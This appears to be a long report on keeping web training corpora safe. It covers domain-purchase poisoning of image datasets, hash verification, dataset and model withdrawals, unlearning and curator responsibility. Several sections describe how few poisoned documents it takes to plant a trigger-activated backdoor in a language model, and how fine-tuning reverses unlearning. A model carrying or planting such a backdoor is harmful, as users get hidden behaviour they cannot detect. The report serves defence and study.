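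Some teams replace dead links to keep the size of their dataset constant. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collects exactly 100,000 pictures from a public list of links. Whenever a download fails permanently, the program takes another link from the 1.7 million remaining. People who run it therefore get different sets of pictures, which is easy to overlook because the sets are all the same size.

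### Buying a lapsed domain

Someone can also change the pictures deliberately. The owner of a website leases its domain name, and anyone can buy the name if the owner stops paying. The buyer then decides what every image address on that domain returns. The captions in the published table stay the same, so a later user downloads the buyer's picture with the original caption.

Carlini and colleagues measured this risk in 2022 and 2023 by counting the images on expired domains and working out how many an attacker could control for $1,000.

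| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B (English) | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. COYO-700M was exposed even when it was new, because it had taken nearly a year to assemble and some of its domains had expired before its release.

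Changing much less than 0.01% of a dataset was enough to affect a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label. In a similar test, they got Stable Diffusion's safety filter to classify a chosen harmless picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have tampered with, though their server returned only a "not found" error.

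The attack was cheap and practical, but there is no known case of it from that period. In CC3M, the researchers found one domain with both a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, they found no malicious changes, although they checked only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed pictures.

### Checking files against their hashes

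The defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file at the time of collection. If x is the original file and x′ is the file that a user receives later, the download script computes the hash H of the new file and keeps it only if

H(x′) = H(x)

Two users who run this check may still be missing different files, but any file they both have for the same entry is identical.

When Carlini and colleagues began, none of the large image datasets they studied had cryptographic hashes of its images. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets added them, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B. LAION had these hashes because of the study, and later matched them against lists of known CSAM. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, so it protects only users who turn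 it on.

It also rejects harmless changes. In CC3M, it would have discarded 62% of the images that were still online in 2023, nearly all of which were probably resized or re-encoded copies of the right picture. A perceptual hash would keep most of them, and COYO-700M's curators published one for each image. Perceptual hashes are good for detecting accidental changes but poor for detecting tampering, because an attacker can adjust a malicious picture until it has the expected hash.

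Few developers will accept losing more than half of the images in an old index, but they could apply the exact check only to domains that have changed owners since the curator collected the links. This would keep most of the images that have changed harmlessly and stop the attack that Carlini and colleagues described. It would not stop someone who hacks a website or persuades its owner to cooperate.

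The hash also protects only against changes made after LAION computed it. LAION hashed its images some months after it finished collecting the links, so a picture replaced during those months would pass the check. The check still matters for the cleaned edition, because LAION compared hash lists with the files as they were in early 2023. A link whose file passed that comparison could lead to an illegal picture now, and a user who doesn't check the hash would download it.

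Curators can avoid most of these problems by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, and replaces any image that has to be removed with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This is possible because the dataset uses only images its maintainers believe are in the public domain. To do the same, the curators of a general web corpus would have to redistribute billions of copyrighted images.

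Storing a corpus's contents doesn't prevent tampering before collection. Wikipedia, a common source of training text, publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it, and every user of that snapshot will get the malicious edit, even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts.

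### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of a model's training text, which would make large models harder to attack. A 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

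The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents.

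This differs from the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, in which the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The results probably differ because the trigger did not appear in the clean text, so adding more clean text did not teach the model any other response to it. Safe images, by contrast, teach a model what to draw instead of unsafe ones.

The team tested for gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but this is a narrow test, and producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, giving subtly bad advice. They got similar results when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. But they did not show that 250 documents could plant such a behaviour during the initial training, or that the number holds for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. In another test, further training on clean text slowly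 weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

An attacker would also have to get the documents past a curator's filters. FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of the machine-generated Nepenthes pages. At that rate, an attacker would need to publish more than 8,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. For someone who owns a few websites, 8,000 pages are not many, and pages written to look normal would probably pass the filters more often.

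Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

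Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all contain both the task and the trigger, so nothing in them links German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists contain the task without German, so the name becomes what predicts German. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

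A curator who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, while a developer who mixes it with similar clean data gets a model with a backdoor. It is less clear how often this would happen with a web corpus. Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. Adding unrelated text weakened the effect, and most of a web corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned page.

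### What a version identifier must fix

A name such as "LAION-2B" or "CommonPool medium" is not enough to identify the data a developer trained on. A useful version identifier has to specify the entries, their contents, the filters and the date.

To specify the entries in a corpus, the curator needs a complete list with a permanent identifier for each one, since two copies can have the same number of entries and still differ. To specify their contents, the curator also needs a hash of each file and the name of the hash function. The name is easy to get wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's image hashes as SHA-256, while LAION itself mentions MD5 and SHA-1. If a corpus consists of text extracted from other files, the curator should also hash the text and record which version of the software extracted it.

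The filters include every threshold, classifier and hash list that the curator used, and simple rules such as a minimum image size. A single date is not enough, because LAION collected its links, hashed the images and checked them against CSAM lists in three different years. Re-LAION-5B partly meets this standard. LAION published its thresholds and the cut-off date for the lists, but did not explain about 258 million missing entries.

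The curator can then compute one hash over the whole list, which changes if anyone alters a single entry. Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping such records in a public log, so that a dishonest or hacked maintainer cannot secretly give different users different tables.

Each developer using a link index also needs a list of the files they downloaded, with their hashes and the download date. Without that list, a developer who learns in 2026 that an entry was illegal or poisoned can't tell whether the file was in the training data of a model trained in 2023.

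## What happens to copies and models after a withdrawal?

Even a developer with a complete record of its training files still has to find out that something was wrong with them. Withdrawing a dataset is a poor way to spread that news. The best evidence comes from two datasets of people's faces and bodies. Both disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, but researchers kept using them.

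### Datasets that stayed in use

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced the use of three datasets. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of public figures that Microsoft had gathered from the web. The creators withdrew both after an investigation criticised how they had collected the data and how others were using it. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face recognition test from 2007, was still officially available.

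No register lists the users of a dataset, so the team had to identify them through citations. They listed all the derived datasets and trained models they could find, along with the paper that introduced each one. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, to collect the papers that cited any of these. Peng read a sample and noted whether each paper had used the data or only mentioned it.

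| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or something derived from it | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on each, so the full totals for that year were probably around 270 and 365. Some of these projects must have started before the withdrawals, since experiments and peer review take months. The counts also don't show how much more the datasets would have been used without a withdrawal. But the counts are probably too low, because the team kept finding derived datasets that were not on its list.

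Withdrawn datasets stayed in use mainly because of derived datasets. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still offered its images. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had earlier counted at least 135 papers that used the data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The most popular derived dataset was a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras. MS-Celeb-1M was even easier to get, because two public archives still had the whole dataset. Five derived datasets also contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

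The creators also gave users little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but the apology did not appear on the dataset's own page, which had stopped working. Both datasets' licences disappeared from the official sites along with the data. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the repositories offered their models under licences that permit commercial use.

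The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a much clearer notice in 2020, when it withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic labels in the dataset, and pornographic pictures taken without consent. Its creators asked people to stop using it and to delete their copies. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that they did not try to repair it because the pictures were too numerous, and at 32 by 32 pixels too small, for people to check by eye. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that hundreds of peer-reviewed papers had used the dataset by then. Two small selections from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are still standard tests for image classifiers. Their curators had relabelled the pictures, so the offensive labels did not carry over, but most people who use CIFAR-10 have probably never heard of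 the withdrawal.

Withdrawn text persists in the same way. In August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group persuaded the site hosting Books3 to remove it. Books3 made up about 12% of The Pile, and everyone who had already downloaded The Pile kept the books. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues could still test language models on 200 of the books.

Scientific journals formally retract papers, but retractions don't reliably reach training data either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, nearly a third, were in peS2o, a large corpus of research papers. In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on peS2o would learn from these papers as if they were still valid. The journals had published retraction notices, but a corpus includes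 a notice only if somebody links it to the paper.

### LAION-5B since 2023

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for LAION-5B, so the evidence consists of individual papers. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (June 2026) describes an image generator trained on 137 million captioned images from LAION-2B, COYO-700M and two smaller datasets. It cites the 2022 release of LAION-2B. The developers filtered out explicit prompts and low-quality images, but such filters don't compare images with lists of known CSAM.

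Other developers use the cleaned edition. Re-LAION-Caption 19M is based on it, and Aubin and colleagues used it to repair their collection of LAION images. They then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known explicit pictures to look for others their filters had missed, and found no more harmful content.

Derived datasets are harder to track. The best known is LAION-Aesthetics. LAION made it by training a model to predict how attractive people would find a picture, then selecting the high-scoring entries from LAION-5B. The largest version has about 1.2 billion entries, and the most selective has about 625,000. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, report that the dataset is still widely used to train image generators. Users have uploaded copies to their own accounts, where LAION can't correct them. *Decoupled Vision-Language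 System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (August 2026) and *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) both list such copies in their references.

The risk that a derived dataset contains known CSAM depends heavily on its size. If the 2,236 links that LAION removed had been spread evenly through LAION-5B, the largest version of LAION-Aesthetics would contain about 460 of them, and the most selective would probably contain none. The links were not spread evenly, so these figures are only rough, but they suggest that a large derived dataset probably contains known CSAM, while a small one may be free of it even if nobody has checked.

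Users can struggle to learn which case applies to them. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked LAION whether anyone had filtered one of its derived datasets for CSAM. A LAION member replied that they believed it had gone through a filter for explicit images, and that LAION probably did not have all of NCMEC's hashes. The user still could not tell from this reply whether the dataset contained CSAM.

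Commercial developers now disclose less about their training data. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, while the documentation for a 2024 version lists only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. They suggest that criticism of LAION may have contributed to this secrecy. If so, the criticism has made it harder to find out who still uses the dataset.

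### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Among the models trained on LAION data, Thiel was especially concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5. The New York company Runway had released it in 2022, and anyone could download its weights. His report called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. He told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on it, and he recommended that platforms stop distributing those without added safety measures.

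Runway's version stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. According to ABC News, Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, a few days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. As with MS-Celeb-1M, Runway's explanation gave people who already had a copy no reason to delete it.

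By 7 September another group had put the same model back on Hugging Face, labelled as deprecated. Hugging Face, which counts downloads over the previous month, showed 3.77 million for this copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Many of these downloads probably come from programs that fetch the model automatically, so the number of people is much smaller. The decline may mean that users are moving to newer models, but the old one was still in heavy use more than a year after the withdrawal.

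The article in the AI Incident Database adds that another platform still offered the original model and hundreds of variants. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined variants on two platforms and found that only 3.7% of those based on Stable Diffusion were designed to produce sexually explicit content. However, variants that imitate a particular real person had hundreds of thousands of downloads, nearly all of them for models that depict women.

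The study also found a similar number of downloads for variants of Flux, a newer image generator. This weakens the case for concentrating on one old model, because people who want to make such images can switch to another. Some of the case remains, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary home computer and its users have spent years making it particularly good at explicit images. In a November 2024 case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn wrote that people were still using the model to generate abuse material, and that there was still an opportunity to prevent more.

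Users may also organise to keep withdrawn material available. In May 2025 a model-sharing platform announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people joined a chat group to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The notice period was fair to uploaders, but it also allowed time for others to copy the models.

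A model can remain available after its training data is withdrawn, even if nobody deliberately preserves the model. One example is NudeNet, a nudity classifier that 29 of the 50 projects reviewed by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection relied on. It isn't obvious that anyone should withdraw it, because it can't produce pictures and moderators can use it to block nude ones. But the victims in the training images may still object to a tool built from their abuse.

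### Retraining and output filters

The most thorough remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on data without the offending items. These items have no influence on the new model unless copies remain in the data. A well-funded company can afford this. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to its documentation. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 processor hours to prepare their cleaned dataset, mostly to write new captions. An image generator that they trained only on this dataset did about as well as its competitors on two standard tests.

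Stability AI had tried a version of this remedy before Thiel's report, when it left explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an openly available model shouldn't be trained on both images of children and explicit images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes the angry reaction from users. Those who objected to the change could keep using version 1.5.

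An output filter leaves the model unchanged and checks what goes in or comes out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, or inspect each picture before the user sees it. If someone finds a way round the filter, the company can fix the filter for everybody at once. Thiel told Hendrix that this makes hosted models easier to fix than models whose weights are public. Stable Diffusion's software also came with a filter for explicit pictures, but users who run it on their own computers can switch the filter off. Common Sense Media (2024) makes the same criticism of later protections against CSAM in Stable Diffusion.

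### How unlearning works, and how long it lasts

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data without retraining the whole model. Suppose A(D) is the model that a developer gets by training on dataset D, and F is the part to forget. An unlearning method U should produce a model that behaves as if F had never been there:

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

Some methods can remove a picture's influence from a model exactly, but the developer has to plan for this before training. The developer divides the data into, say, 1,000 parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To forget one picture, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. This doesn't suit a case like LAION-5B. If 2,236 pictures were scattered at random among 1,000 parts, about 890 parts would contain at least one, and the developer would have to retrain the models for all of them.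 Each small model would also have only a thousandth of the data to learn from, which is far too little for a good image generator.

Most methods are therefore approximate and adjust the finished model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known one for image generators. These models start from random noise and repeatedly estimate how much of it to remove. Let n be the model's estimate without a prompt, and n_c its estimate when the prompt names the unwanted concept. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. The method trains the model to give a new estimate for that prompt:

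new estimate = n − η (n_c − n)

Here η is a positive number that sets the strength. If n is 2 and n_c is 5 for some pixel, an η of 1 gives a target of −1, so the prompt now pulls the picture away from the concept. The method doesn't need the original training pictures, but it does have the model partly generate pictures of the thing it is supposed to forget. A developer can't lawfully do that for CSAM and would have to erase a legal concept such as nudity instead.

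Approximate unlearning changes how a model responds, but the underlying knowledge may remain. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on image generators and found that erased concepts came back after further training, even on unrelated material. This matters for Stable Diffusion because its users train it further. Someone who only wanted a model better at landscapes could restore an erased concept by accident.

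Language models have the same weakness. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of further training. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text still lacked much of the hazardous biology knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training. The experiments used different models and data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But with a gap this large, leaving material out from the start is very probably more durable than removing it later, at least for specialised knowledge.

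Retraining may not permanently remove an ability that a model can easily reassemble from common material. Even the cleanest image generator that Friedrich and colleagues trained became less safe with further training.

Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on a company's servers, because users who can only send prompts can't retrain it and the company can add an output filter. Even then, a model that no longer responds to a prompt may respond to an unusual wording of it, so the company has to keep testing.

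### Ordered deletion

A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has done this several times. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures, as well as the pictures of customers who had closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

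Deleting the model takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules. A company that has to delete only the data keeps the model, which is usually worth more. Deleting the model also avoids the uncertainties of unlearning, because nobody has to prove that the model has forgotten anything.

Requiring developers to delete every model trained on a withdrawn web corpus could easily be disproportionate. The CSAM in LAION-5B probably added little to what models trained on the dataset can do, so destroying them all would cost a great deal and prevent little new abuse. The argument for deletion is much stronger when a developer has deliberately trained a model on illegal images, or when the model is mainly useful for making them. A regulator also needs to know which models used the data, and many developers don't disclose this.

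An order binds only the parties it names. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid could comply because they or their suppliers controlled the models. An order against Runway could have made it remove its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face sooner, but would not have removed the copies on users' computers. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero in December 2023 that those copies could not be taken back.

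### Once the weights are public

The remaining option is to make the model harder to get and less attractive to use. Thiel argued that legitimate platforms could stop offering it, so that it would remain available only in obscure places. A determined offender would still find a copy, but a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate might not. Runway's removal did not test this, because a new copy appeared on the same platform within days. A proper test would require the major hosts to act together and keep removing new copies.

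Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that hosts could recognise misused models by their hashes, as they do with illegal images. Hosts could then block identical files automatically. But further training changes the file and therefore its cryptographic hash, so hash matching would miss most of the variants that concern child-protection groups.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a method for judging, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised an image generator in harmful content, including CSAM. Hosts need such a method because they can't lawfully test a suspicious model by asking it for illegal images. The researchers developed the method with legal adult content and also evaluated it on small add-on files specialised for CSAM, without ever possessing those files. The method can't help with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is a general-purpose model,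 but it could help a host decide which variants to remove.

App developers can also replace the old model. O'Brien and Hadero reported in 2023 that other applications still included Stable Diffusion 1.5. People using such an app may not know which model it runs, but if the developer switches to a safer one, they all get it, including those who would never have read a withdrawal notice.

One good reason not to erase every copy is that researchers may need to study them. Thiel said that some researchers still needed Stable Diffusion 1.5 to learn how its training data had affected it. Peng and colleagues describe the same conflict between deletion and research for datasets, since nobody can examine the effects of data that no longer exist. Giving a few approved researchers access to the model would meet this need. Research wouldn't justify keeping CSAM in an archive, however, and studies of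 the original LAION-5B can use its captions, scores and hashes without the images.

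## Who maintains these corpora, and who accepts responsibility?

Answering complaints, tracing copies and rechecking a dataset against new hash lists take people and money. The organisations behind the main web corpora have very different amounts of both. None appears to have become a full steward, meaning a party that accepts a continuing duty to maintain a dataset and answer for its contents.

### The maintainers in 2026

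Common Crawl, which supplies much of the raw material, is a very small organisation. Its *Our Team* page listed twelve staff and volunteers in 2025, only four of them with technical job titles, and announcements from 2026 name a few more engineers. According to Cause IQ's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, its filings for 2023 showed no employees, so those listed were presumably volunteers or contractors.

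For most of its history, Common Crawl got nearly all of its money from the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. According to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, the family foundation gave $500,000 in 2024, about a third of that year's revenue. Revenue rose from about $1.3 million in 2023 to $1.5 million in 2024, while spending rose from $600,000 to $1.3 million.

LAION, which built LAION-5B with volunteers, calls itself a non-profit with limited resources but gives no figures.

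Hugging Face, a company that investors valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, hosts other people's datasets and curates its own. For hosted datasets such as CommonPool, it offers a tool from another company, Spawning AI, that lets people search for their information and ask for its removal. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people must first find out that they are in the dataset.

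The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the text corpus Dolma and has a form for requests to remove personal data from it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project the institute leads to build open models for science. The institute's one recorded grant to Common Crawl, the source of most of Dolma's text, was $25,000 in 2023.

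The institute also distributes C4. Google had published the code for building C4 but not the finished text, so the institute ran the code and put the result online. If someone finds illegal text in C4, it isn't obvious whether fixing it is up to Google, which chose the filters, or the institute, which made the copy most people download.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a non-profit institute in 2023. In 2025, it worked with several partners to release the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. New projects can use this dataset instead of The Pile, but its release does not affect old copies of The Pile.

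CommonPool may be the hardest of these datasets to maintain. Researchers from many institutions came together to curate it as a single project, and such a team has no permanent staff to answer complaints after the project ends.

### Common Crawl's dispute with publishers

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archive still contained articles that publishers had asked it to remove. The publishers included the New York Times and those represented by the Danish group that got Books3 taken down. The magazine wrote that Common Crawl "appears to be lying to publishers about its activities".

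Common Crawl's executive director denied this the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). The archive consists of WARC files, a standard format for archiving web pages, and he wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit these files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. He added that nobody at Common Crawl had ever called this work instantaneous or complete.

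Removing pages is technically difficult. Each file holds many pages, and an index records where each one begins. Cutting out a page moves everything after it, so the index no longer points to the right places, and researchers who used the old file can't repeat their work exactly. A publisher's pages may also be scattered across more than a hundred snapshots.

Deletion is still possible, though this makes it expensive. Common Crawl could write a new version of each affected file and rebuild the index. It reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time, as News/Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) points out. The files are immutable mainly because Common Crawl has decided not to change them.

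Hiding pages from the search tools achieves much less, because the curators of large corpora such as FineWeb process the archive files in bulk and still collect the hidden pages. But a publisher that looks up its own site sees "no captures" and may conclude that its articles are gone.

Skrenta argued that this message only reflects how Common Crawl generates its indices. That is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same post, that Common Crawl makes the affected addresses inaccessible in its tools. The contradiction doesn't prove intent to deceive, but the message "hidden, still stored" would have avoided the misunderstanding.

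Two months before the article, Common Crawl (2025) had started a public registry of websites whose owners had sent legal requests to opt out. It explained that many users of the archive didn't know about these requests. The registry lets a curator drop the listed sites from the next corpus. But News/Media Alliance, a trade association of US publishers, complained in April 2026 that the registry contains no instruction against using the listed sites' older pages. It also reported that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result.

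The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete archived articles promptly on request and to ban the use of its archive for AI. Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the opt-out effort, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

In June a second trade association, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Its most serious accusation, as reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), was that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal instructions, then said much later that technical costs prevented it from doing so. The association's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) mentions further work on the registry and on a standard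 way for websites to state their AI preferences, but does not mention deleting archived pages.

This dispute is about copyright, and Common Crawl rarely stores pictures, so it has little direct bearing on images of abuse. But the archive contains people's addresses, phone numbers and private messages that someone else posted. If Common Crawl won't rewrite old files for the New York Times, a private person has little reason to expect it to do so for them.

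### What each party accepts

LAION says it takes "full accountability for the accuracy of our publications", including its datasets, but that it cannot correct everything on the public web by itself. Accuracy is a strange standard for a dataset's contents, since an entry can give the correct address and caption of a picture that should never have been included.

LAION accepts less responsibility in its *FAQ*. It tells people who want a photograph or video removed to contact the site hosting the file, because LAION stores no originals and so "there is nothing to remove". Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. A LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators were "not hosting any of these images".

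Thiel blames LAION's curators, the developers of early Stable Diffusion and the large platforms that had not rescanned old uploads. He told Hendrix that the law was not written for a case where someone has a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion, and that policy should focus on transparency before strict rules about distribution.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection called the presence of known abuse images in shared datasets "largely preventable". It says distributors and users should both make sure a dataset contains none, with help from organisations that can verify images if necessary. Distributors should also give users a way to report what they find, and research ethics boards should ask where a project's data comes from. Such questions might have exposed the problem with NudeNet years earlier, though many boards don't closely review work on data that is already public.

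In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, the computer scientist Ritwik Gupta (2024) makes a harsher proposal. He calls for strict liability for anyone who releases unvetted web-scale data, which would make them liable even if nobody could show they had been careless. He also faults NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which accepted the LAION-5B paper and gave it an award. Reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns, but the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance after acknowledging that the work would circulate anyway.

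Rejecting the paper probably wouldn't have stopped the dataset, but the conference could have required a check against hash lists before giving the dataset an award that encouraged other researchers to use it.

### Are links content?

LAION is right that only the site hosting a picture can take it down, so sending people there is good advice if the site responds to complaints.

But the table's main purpose is to let people download the pictures, and LAION recommends a tool for doing so. LAION also had every picture while it was building the table, when checking them would have been easiest.

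LAION's conduct also undermines the argument. When it cleaned the dataset, it removed more than 2,000 links to suspected CSAM or photographs of children, so the dataset evidently contained something LAION could remove. It could delete the row for a patient's medical records in the same way, and it now offers this to people in the EU through its form for personal data. Even though the hosting site is responsible for the file, the curator is still responsible for directing thousands of downloads to it.

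Curators of text corpora can't use this argument at all, since they distribute the text itself.

### Does a research-only notice shift the duty?

A curator can't foresee every use of a dataset, so it is reasonable to warn users, as LAION did, and expect them to test their own models. But a curator who expects commercial use can't rely on a notice discouraging it. LAION released the cleaned edition under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and it acknowledges that companies often train on such datasets.

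A research-only notice also does nothing about illegal images. A university that downloads such an image has a copy just as a company does, and the victim has the same reason to want it deleted.

Users may be unable to carry out the duties a curator leaves to them. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads the pictures in a link index is responsible for following each website's terms. They studied English entries in CommonPool's small edition, where the 50 largest sources supplied about 45% of the pictures. Sixty percent of these pictures came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping.

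Two researchers classified the terms of the 50 sources by hand. Checking the same sources' rules for automated visitors required requests to 96,436 addresses, because large sites deliver pictures from many servers. These figures are for a sample of one in a thousand entries and leave out the smaller sources that supplied the other 55% of the sample's pictures.

A curator could do this work once and publish the results with the table. If every user has to do it, most won't. A notice can fairly leave users responsible for choices only they can make, such as what to build and whom to sell it to, but it is a poor way to assign checks that would have the same result for every user.

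### Should those who profit pay?

AI companies gain a great deal from free web data, so it seems fair for them to help pay for its upkeep, and some already do. News/Media Alliance calculated from tax filings that more than 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024 came from donors closely linked to generative AI companies or data brokers. Over half of that came from Anthropic, OpenAI and a foundation backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

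Skrenta had described donations from organisations including AI companies as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The other published figures fit the Alliance's account better. Grantable lists revenue of about $1.5 million for 2024. The grants it records from the Elbaz foundation and two other non-profit donors total $610,000, which leaves nearly 60% from other sources. Some of that may not have come from AI companies, and the Alliance's category is broad. Still, Skrenta's description fits Common Crawl's first fifteen years much better than 2024.

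The Alliance treats the donations as evidence that Common Crawl serves AI companies, while Skrenta says no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects or removes. Nothing published shows that a donor has influenced a removal. But an organization that depends on donations from AI companies has a reason to avoid the ban on AI use that publishers want.

Common Crawl's terms also require users to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses, if their use of the archive for AI leads to legal claims. This protects a small non-profit from the consequences of what large companies do with its data, but does nothing for people whose information is in the archive.

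Who profits from a dataset is therefore a good guide to who should pay for its maintenance, but not to who should do the work. OpenAI can give Common Crawl money, but only Common Crawl can change the official archive. A student who earns nothing from a dataset still has to delete an illegal image from it.

### Should those best able to detect act?

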